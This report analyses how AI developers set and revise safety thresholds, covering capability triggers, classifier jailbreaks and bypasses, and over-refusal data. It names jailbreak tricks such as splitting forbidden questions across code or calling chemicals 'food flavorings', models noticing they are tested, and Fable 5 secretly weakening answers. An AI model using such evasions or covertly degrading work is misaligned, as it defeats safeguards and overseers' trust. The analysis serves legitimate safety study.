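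OpenAI kept tightening its limits for teenagers. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a stricter default version for anyone who seems to be under 18 and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. But stricter written rules don't guarantee fewer misses. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the new version and called it "unsafe", Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, said it "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous version.

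The legal pressure is still almost entirely about failures to detect danger. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and by December a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In one of them, a father in Lebanon blames dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter that blocked those words would mostly block harmless uses, such as philosophy homework, so if the father is right, only a system that followed the whole exchange could have caught the danger.

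## Dangerous-capability triggers set off as a precaution

Besides screening conversations, developers have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or a restricted release. They decide once per model, and if they wrongly clear a dangerous one, they may never find out. Suppose a company cleared ten models that could help attackers, and each had a 1% chance of leading to an attack. The chance of no attack at all would still be about 90%, so a few years without an attack are weak evidence that the company judged its models correctly.

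A false alarm also has larger consequences than one blocked question. The company delays a launch, pays for security and extra computing, and may keep some customers out. It also puts filters on a model that doesn't need them, and those filters wrongly flag some harmless requests. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted these consequences without having established that the model was dangerous.

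### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic switched on the safeguards for that threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, though it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

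In a trial that Anthropic described in Opus 4's system card, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. The trial therefore couldn't show that Opus 4 would help anyone build a weapon, but it made it hard to argue that the model would be useless to someone trying.

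Anthropic had also expected to reach this point. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require ASL-3, but that the company began preparing the safeguards anyway because near-future models might. The explanation doesn't mention any publicised misuse of a Claude model.

The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic designed them to stop long, step-by-step help with weapons and universal jailbreaks, but didn't try to block single facts such as the formula for sarin. It also offered rewards for finding jailbreaks and adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One of these limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a file as large as a model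 would take a long time to steal.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had exempted only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get weapons help through a universal jailbreak than by stealing the model, and that few employees could steal it. That may be correct, but the timing suggests that the difficulty of meeting the old standard also influenced the change.

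Anthropic had triggered the safeguards on weak evidence, and it also failed to apply part of them from the first day. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access during the 11 months when the biology classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats, and that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message those people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

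### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI classified as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and had chosen "a precautionary approach".

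The rating triggered training to refuse dangerous biology requests, classifiers on every conversation, a second model to examine what they flagged, and a process for banning users.

ChatGPT agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without the "High" rating. Something other than the scores must therefore explain why the agent received that rating. The agent's tools may have made the same knowledge more useful to an attacker, and OpenAI did list access to a computer terminal among the new risks. Another possibility is that OpenAI now required less evidence than it had in April. It had written in February that its models were on the cusp of helping novices, so it had time to build safeguards, and once those existed, a false alarm would do much less harm.

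OpenAI soon repeated the precaution. When it released GPT-5 in August, OpenAI explained the rating of the model's reasoning version in almost identical words.

### How sure a company has to be

A company that activates safeguards because it can't rule out a danger has chosen a low threshold for acting. Under the version of its policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard of safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

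The effect of such a rule depends on how good the tests are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model can give novices real help, and a test catches 80% of such models and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If the model passes, there is still about a 10% chance that it's dangerous. A company that adds safeguards only when danger is more likely than not would release the model without them, while a company that wants the chance below 5% would add them. If the test instead caught 99% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, a pass would leave only a 0.4% chance of danger, and neither company would add safeguards.

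Poor tests cause the company that requires proof of danger to miss more dangerous models, and the company that requires proof of safety to restrict more harmless ones.

Like the radiologist who acts at a 5% chance of cancer, the second company treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published such a number. OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence would be true whether it thought the chance was 5% or 90%, so outsiders can tell almost nothing from it about how cautious OpenAI was.

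The precaution still looks reasonable for Opus 4 because its false alarms did little harm. In tests Anthropic published in January 2025, an earlier version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. Those are small drawbacks for protection against a mass-casualty weapon, even if the weapon is unlikely. The much wider biology blocks on Fable 5 would be harder to defend this way without better evidence of danger.

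By October 2026 Anthropic thought it had such evidence. In a public reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had seen concerning results in its biology trials and had blocked what may have been attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. These findings support caution about later models more than they show that Opus 4 was dangerous in 2025.

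When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests cleared the model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July instead commits the company to maintaining or improving those safeguards. The provisional precaution has become the minimum, which is easy to justify as long as each new model is more capable than the last.

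### How the rules changed

Companies can also move a trigger by rewriting how much evidence it requires or which abilities it counts as dangerous. The second kind of change resembles Anthropic's decision to let Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a third set of rules, the Frontier Safety Framework. The table lists the main revisions at the three companies.

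| Date | Company | Change | Effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more tests, no longer to more safeguards | Looser | The ability is less dangerous than first thought |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter | Clarify what needs more than ASL-3 |
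| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may be reduced if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Looser | The rival has already raised the risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security needn't stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft is not the main route to misuse |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter | Research on manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No promise to meet the strictest standards alone | Looser | Rivals might not follow |
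| May 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Looser | Closer match to the threat |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower threshold for automated AI research | Looser | The threshold is hard to define |

None of the companies attributed any of these changes to a public failure. The theory that a notorious miss leads to tightening doesn't fit most of the changes, which went in the opposite direction. Complaints about false alarms don't explain them well either, because very few users know which threshold their chatbot has crossed.

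Competition explains more of Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The rewrite separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It admitted that this hadn't happened yet. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as the product of more than two years' experience with the policy.

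Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead on a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all of its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards. Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei replied, listed the rewrite among Anthropic's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Both descriptions seem accurate, since a unilateral commitment to stop is meant to limit flexibility.

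OpenAI's clause about rivals follows similar reasoning. If nine out of ten attackers whom OpenAI blocks would use another company's model instead, blocking them prevents only a tenth as much harm, and the best threshold is higher. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them. OpenAI tried to limit this effect by requiring itself to confirm that the rival's release has happened, announce any reduction in its safeguards, judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. If both companies had been responding to the same scandal, they would more likely have moved in the same direction.

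Google DeepMind handles uncertainty by setting an early alert threshold below each critical level, so that it can do more testing and preparation before anyone decides whether a model is dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in the company's judgment, not the critical level. Using two thresholds is a good way to distinguish a vague suspicion from a firm finding, although the company can still misjudge either. Google DeepMind has also written that how far it follows its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules.

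Difficulty with testing led to other revisions. Anthropic's first policy required a buffer, meaning that its tests had to give warning before a model with six times as much effective computing could reach a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the requirement because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. In the same announcement, it disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that one round had finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic found these shortcomings in its own review, and it responded mostly by relaxing the rules it had failed to meet.

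The two most recent changes deserve more suspicion, because Anthropic made them when its models were close to the thresholds. On 26 May 2026 it changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross it by being able to "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks later. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges, according to Constantin, that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old threshold.

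The new wording may describe the danger better. The change probably had little immediate effect on what attackers could get, because Anthropic was already blocking most biology requests on Fable 5. But it did let the company report that its models hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the bar for changing a rule should be higher when an event the rule covers is pending. Otherwise, a company can avoid setting off a trigger by moving it whenever a model gets close.

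Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July, a week before the date its August report covers. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress at the same rate, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. But those other factors could hide the ability the threshold is supposed to detect.

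### Would Anthropic have noticed a higher risk?

Whether Anthropic's triggers are too lenient depends on the quality of its evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed that evidence several times. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

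A reassuring result from a method that often misses high risk is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the method rates the risk as low in 95% of cases where it is low and 60% of cases where it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 14%.

METR's review was fairly light. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, so the published report probably gives readers too favourable a picture.

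In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) doubted that the company's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, because a model may notice that it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

METR had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

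Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, that much doubt would probably have been enough to activate stronger safeguards. Under the July 2026 rule, a model crosses the automated research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so the burden is now to show that a model is above the threshold rather than below it. Anthropic had already written in February that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable new models without waiting for one to cross that threshold. The reports are a sensible partial precaution, but they help much less if the tests behind them can't detect the danger.

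### Reactions to failure

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk is the clearest case in which publicised incidents changed a judgment about a whole model. The company raised the rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Constantin reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the decision.

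By its own account, Anthropic raised its risk estimate further than its main arguments required. Judging by METR's criticism, the earlier estimate of "very low" seems to have been overconfident, so the increase was not necessarily an overcorrection. The policy attaches no new safeguards to a step from "very low" to "low", so the change mostly affected how Anthropic described the risk.

Governments can set off a trigger of their own, as the US government did with its export-control order against Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that year at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A presidential order had called for a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it created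 no licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice.

The limit on GPT-5.6 could be a reaction to the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, an ordinary precaution about a powerful model, or both. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement. Without knowing what officials had found, outsiders can't tell whether the officials would have asked for the same limit if nobody had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

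Developers' triggers therefore don't fit the pattern of reaction to public failure well, and government restrictions may fit it better. Anthropic and OpenAI activated their biology safeguards before any known disaster, because they expected their models to become dangerous. When they later loosened their rules, they mainly cited competition and the difficulty of testing, but the convenience of a narrower definition may have been another reason. No developer has yet faced a catastrophe that investigators traced to a model it had cleared, which would be the most direct test of the theory. For now, METR's reviews give more reason to worry about under-detection than about excessive caution.

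## Comparing the cases: did thresholds overcorrect?

The table lists the AI cases described so far and adds one from January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised versions of other people's photos.

| Event | Error that drew attention | Change and speed | Published size | Both error rates known, before and after? | Reversed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
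| Bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, June 2026 | Miss | Tighter in under three weeks | Over 99% of the reported technique blocked | No | Yes, by September |
| Fable 5's biology blocks, June 2026 | False alarms | Looser in two months | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No | No sign of it |
| Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development, June 2026 | Secretly weakened answers | Visible within two days, probably with more false alarms | None | No | No sign of it |
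| Codex's Guardian, July 2026 | False alarms | Looser in four days | None | No | The loosening was itself a reversal |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Miss | Tighter, though the rule probably changed before the shooting | From 15–30 police referrals a year to over 200 a quarter | No | No sign of it |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | Miss | Tighter within weeks of the lawsuit | Desired replies on suicide up from 77% to 91% | No | Partly, for adults |
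| Safeguards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | None known | Tighter at launch | None | No | No |
| Grok's image edits, January 2026 | Miss | Tighter in about two weeks | None | No | No sign of it |

Outsiders can't measure overcorrection in any of these cases, because nobody outside the companies has both error rates from before and after the change. Only the July tightening of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier looks like a probable overcorrection by a company, a judgment about how little harm the change could prevent.

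The direction of the changes is weak evidence of overcorrection. Companies became stricter around all four publicised misses, but a company would also become stricter if it had learned exactly the right amount from a miss or had just been sued. Reversals are ambiguous too, because a company might loosen a threshold after going too far or after improving its detector. The size and timing of the changes are more informative, as are experiments that measure sensitivity and threshold separately.

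### What changes when the instructions change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth sent 13 models the same requests and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The eight kinds of prompt included instructions to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests, or to ask about unclear ones. Each kind came in vaguer and more explicit versions.

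All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average c was 0.30 with the "refuse" prompts and 0.55 with the "answer" prompts, where a lower c means more willingness to refuse. At the average d' (the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones) of about 2.37, a model would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the "refuse" prompts, and 74% and 4% with the "answer" prompts. The kind of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d' (partial eta squared).

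More explicit prompts also lowered the threshold. The average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with prompts that also said what to do in doubtful cases, while d' barely changed. Clearer rules are a natural response to a scandal, and in this experiment they mostly made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

The results are less certain for the newest models. Ten models got 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 28 to 30, because running them is expensive. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the two shares were 21.5% and 6.0%, so the pattern held. But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so refusing one more raises a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. An AI judge classified the responses, and a person who checked 105 from the three newest models agreed with only 72 of its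 labels. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted anything short of an outright refusal as a miss, even if the model had offered a safe alternative.

Switching models affected detection far more than rewriting the prompt did. Among the ten models that received all 850 requests, d' ranged from 0.98 for a version of DeepSeek to 3.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

Thresholds can also move unintentionally. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that attaching an empty white picture to a request clearly changed the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, went from refusing 40% of harmless requests to 74%, while a version of LLaVA went from refusing 62% of harmful requests to 29%. Sensitivity also changed in some settings, usually for the worse. A jump in refusals after a scandal could therefore have an unrelated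 cause, such as more people attaching pictures.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tried to move the threshold without changing sensitivity. In their main test, which isn't about safety, models judge whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They added a signal to four models' internal activity that made them readier to say yes, then trained each model to imitate its own altered copy. After training, all four were readier to act, both on this test and on six others. Their sensitivity on the main test didn't change significantly, although for two of them the data were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. Much of the shift on yes-or-no questions was just a greater tendency to answer "yes".

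Such a shift generally made models more accurate if they had been too reluctant to act, but it made most of those that had been too ready to act less accurate. In a related experiment, Dong and colleagues pushed five models towards acting and measured their accuracy on five tests. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test. When they first used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of the push, accuracy fell in only one. A company that moves its threshold away from the latest error, without checking whether it was too strict or too lenient to begin with, risks making its model less accurate, as happened in the first version of the experiment.

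Training the models on correct answers worked much better, raising accuracy on the main test by 17 to 24 percentage points. It also increased sensitivity and brought the threshold close to where it should be, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to the other tests. This is a reason for caution about retraining a classifier on one publicised technique, as Anthropic did in July, because a classifier can catch that technique more than 99% of the time and still miss a new one.

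These experiments also suggest that the fastest responses to a scandal are the least likely to improve detection. A company can rewrite instructions in an afternoon, but collecting examples and retraining a classifier takes weeks. The AI cases are consistent with this. OpenAI fixed Guardian in four days by restoring its old instructions, while Anthropic needed two months to retrain its biology classifier.

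### How both errors can fall

Anthropic's work on blocking weapons-related requests is the best evidence that a company can reduce both misses and false alarms. Its detectors, called Constitutional Classifiers, are trained on examples generated from written constitutions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product.

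An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues had described harmless content in more detail, trained on more varied examples and recalibrated the thresholds. When they replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts, fewer succeeded against the improved version than against the prototype. That comparison favors the improved version, because the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype.

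The next generation of classifiers had to handle two tricks that Anthropic found in its own tests. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across the lines of a computer program and have the model reassemble it, or they could get the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the answer can easily miss the second trick, and lowering its threshold enough to catch it might also block recipes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead built a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The final version adds the low-compute probe of the model's internal activity that Anthropic later used for Fable 5.

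The table gives their results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
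| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version did better than the previous generation on both errors, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weak because it rests on one vulnerability. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a gap at least this large in the final version's favour would still appear about one time in seven. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce an advantage that large only about one time in 20. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The paid testers found no attack that made the two-stage version answer every question in full detail, but other experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

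False alarms also fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure. In the direct comparison above, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about 32%. The 87% drop announced in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the new system's 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, a figure that came from a different classifier and different traffic.

A company can still be strict when its detection improves. Five months after this work appeared, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it thought the new model was more dangerous.

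### Vivid errors and hindsight

If companies overreact to vivid errors, we would expect them to change their thresholds quickly to avoid whichever error the public has just seen, go further than the evidence supports, and pay little attention to the error nobody sees.

The public sees different errors with different safeguards. A biologist whose question Fable 5 blocks sees a notice and can post it online, but someone who has found a jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet. With police referrals, the public sees the cases a company failed to report. This difference should push companies to block less and report more, which is broadly what happened in 2026, when Anthropic loosened its biology classifier and OpenAI referred many more users to the police.

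Hindsight bias makes the visible error look even worse. In the earlier example of a system that screens a billion users, a flagged user had about one chance in 1,000 of planning a mass attack. Suppose a reviewer then reads the user's conversation and finds that it is of a kind 50 times as common among attackers as among other flagged users. The chance rises to about 5%. After an attack, everyone who rereads the conversation knows that the user was planning one, and they don't see the other 95% of such conversations, which no attack followed.

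OpenAI wrote that it had judged the Tumbler Ridge account on "what we could see at that time". That is the right standard, but using it doesn't guarantee the right decision. A 5% chance of a mass shooting may well justify a call to the police, since it implies only 19 needless calls for each attacker reported. Hindsight bias can lead critics to accuse reviewers of misreading the evidence when their actual mistake was giving too little weight to the harm of missing an attacker.

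People who complain about false alarms have an even greater advantage. They know from the start that their questions are harmless, so a block immediately looks stupid to them, even though the classifier has only the words they typed.

Vividness can't explain all the changes, though. OpenAI and Anthropic switched on their strongest biology safeguards in 2025 without any known disaster. OpenAI had probably made its referral criteria more flexible before the shooting. The outcry over Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development was a complaint about restrictions, yet it led to a change that Anthropic expected to cause more false alarms.

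The increase in referrals has also lasted longer than a purely emotional reaction would have. OpenAI made its 200 referrals between five and eight months after the shooting, whereas the obstetricians in Singh's study went back to normal within days. English councils are a better comparison because they changed their procedures as well as their attitudes.

The July tightening fits best, but the vivid error may have affected government officials more than Anthropic, which mainly wanted its model back.

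### Learning, lawsuits and regulators

After a failure, a company should change its safeguards roughly in proportion to what it learns from the failure. OpenAI did this when it worked on ChatGPT's weakness in long conversations, which it had admitted after the Raine lawsuit. Anthropic learned much less from Amazon's bypass, and OpenAI can infer very little from one missed attacker about how many attackers use ChatGPT.

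If a company is instead responding to new liability from lawsuits or regulators, its threshold should follow its legal exposure, even when it has learned nothing new about the danger, and should stay tight for as long as the exposure lasts. In most of these cases the exposure is also one-sided, so liability should produce steady tightening rather than swings. Families and governments have sued OpenAI over missed warnings, while few people could show a court that a refused answer had done them much harm.

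OpenAI has kept making ChatGPT's rules for teenagers stricter, which fits this prediction. The rules for adults don't fit it, because OpenAI announced while the Raine lawsuit was still open that it would relax them, and a company that cared only about liability would have waited.

Liability also only partly explains the police referrals. The families' lawsuits began in April 2026, so they could have influenced how reviewers applied the criteria over the summer, but they can't explain the criteria themselves, which OpenAI had probably adopted before the shooting. British Columbia sued too late in September to have had much effect on the third quarter's figures.

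The extent of OpenAI's liability is unclear. British Columbia's suit makes eight claims under California law, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI*, by the commentator P. K. Sharma (2026), and no court has ever applied the suit's central principle, the duty to warn, to an AI company. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) discusses a legal framework for reporting serious online threats that would settle the question. Until it is settled, a cautious lawyer might advise reporting more people than any court would eventually require.

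Regulation best explains what Anthropic did in July, but it doesn't explain what the company did next as well. Anthropic released Opus 5 with looser cybersecurity rules 24 days after officials lifted the order, even though the government could have restricted Fable again at any time. Officials may have accepted the change in private. If they didn't, fear of the government influenced Anthropic's later decisions less than its first one.

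### Starting strict and loosening later

Anthropic's own, more flattering account is that it launches a powerful model with a very wide safety margin, so that people can use it for other things, and narrows the margin as its classifiers improve. If that is right, we would expect the company to announce the loosening in advance, nearly all the changes to go in that direction, and misses not to rise.

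The biology safeguards match this well, since Anthropic promised at launch to narrow them. The company's researchers had already followed the same sequence in 2025, when they first built a classifier that refused 44% of traffic and then a usable one. This sequence can therefore explain why the safeguards were strict in June and looser in August, even if no scandal or complaints influenced them.

The July tightening is the clearest evidence that the thresholds did not move purely according to plan. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, and the plan did not include blocking more debugging three weeks later.

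OpenAI's cases fit the plan even less. The company made few police referrals at first and many more later. Its restrictions on mental-health conversations came years after ChatGPT's launch. Altman described those restrictions as a temporary precaution only when he announced that they would end, which is weaker evidence of a plan than a statement published beforehand would have been.

Even a real plan may end at the wrong threshold, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to hurry. Axios presented the September changes as part of an effort to keep customers, when many people expected Anthropic to file to go public within weeks.

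### Grok and the overdue tightening

A company can tighten a threshold quickly, under public pressure, and still be right. Many of the people who misused Grok did so openly on the social network X, replying to someone's photo and asking the chatbot to undress the person or put them in a bikini. The targets were mostly women, and some were children. The users stated plainly what they wanted, so even a poor detector could have caught most of the requests.

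X first limited image generation in these replies to paying subscribers, which meant fewer people could make such pictures but didn't make Grok more likely to refuse a request. In mid-January, after regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The change must have blocked some harmless requests, such as those from people editing their own holiday photos, but these people lost very little. If one sexualised image made without consent is at least as bad as ten wrongly refused edits, Grok should refuse whenever the chance of misuse is above 1 in 11. The chance is far higher than that when a stranger asks to undress someone, so the earlier setting clearly under-detected misuse. Reporters who tested Grok over the next few weeks could still get some of these images, so the correction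 probably didn't go far enough.

The Grok case can't show which explanation of threshold changes is right, because every pressure favored a stricter threshold. The harm was vivid, regulators were investigating, and the evidence justified making the threshold much stricter.

### Failures that changed nothing

Nearly every case in the table became known because something changed. When a company reads about its own mistake but leaves its threshold alone because it thinks the setting was about right, journalists have much less to write about. If companies changed a threshold after 10 of 40 publicised failures, researchers who studied eight of those 10 but only one of the other 30 would find a change in eight of nine cases, although the true rate is one in four.

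Public failures are also more likely where the threshold was badly placed. Suppose two companies have equally good classifiers (d' = 3), but one sets its threshold at c = 0 and misses 7% of harmful requests, while the other sets it at c = 0.77 and misses 23%. If they receive the same number of harmful requests, a notorious miss is more than three times as likely at the second company. If c = 0 is the best setting, the second company should tighten its threshold, and an observer who looks only at notorious misses will mostly see companies tightening for good reason. This may be part of what happened with Grok, and with the English councils that had been leaving children at home too long.

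Two days of outrage over Fable 5's hidden limits changed little beyond how users found out about a refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic kept the category, unpersuaded that it was refusing the wrong things.

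Anthropic's handling of its biology safeguards is an even better example of a company not overcorrecting. A week after it loosened them, news came out that contractors had used its models without the bioweapon classifiers. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic was still promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, Axios reported. Leaving the threshold alone was reasonable because the contractors' filters had been switched off, not set too leniently. But the case is a weak test of how a company responds to real pressure, because the story had no victim and got less attention than a shooting or a lawsuit.

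Even a complete list of publicised failures would need a comparison with periods when nothing went wrong, because thresholds drift between versions of a model for many reasons. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The earlier release tended not to recommend action even when it was warranted, while the later one recommended it too readily. If there had been a scandal between the two releases, it would have seemed the obvious explanation for the change.

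## Setting the costs of each error in advance

A company that knows how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss can calculate where to set its threshold. None of the companies in the cases above has published that number. Each can therefore wait until a miss has made the news to decide how much weight misses deserve, when it is hardest to decide calmly.

### Finding the number

Few people could say offhand how many blocked requests are as bad as one missed attack, but the question is easier to answer in parts. Suppose a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time, worth $5, and one in 10,000 of the harmful requests that get through contributes to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The average miss then does $100,000 of damage, so it is as bad as 20,000 false alarms. These figures are only illustrative, but security researchers can use what they know about attacks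 to argue about some of them, and programmers can say how much time they lose to false alarms.

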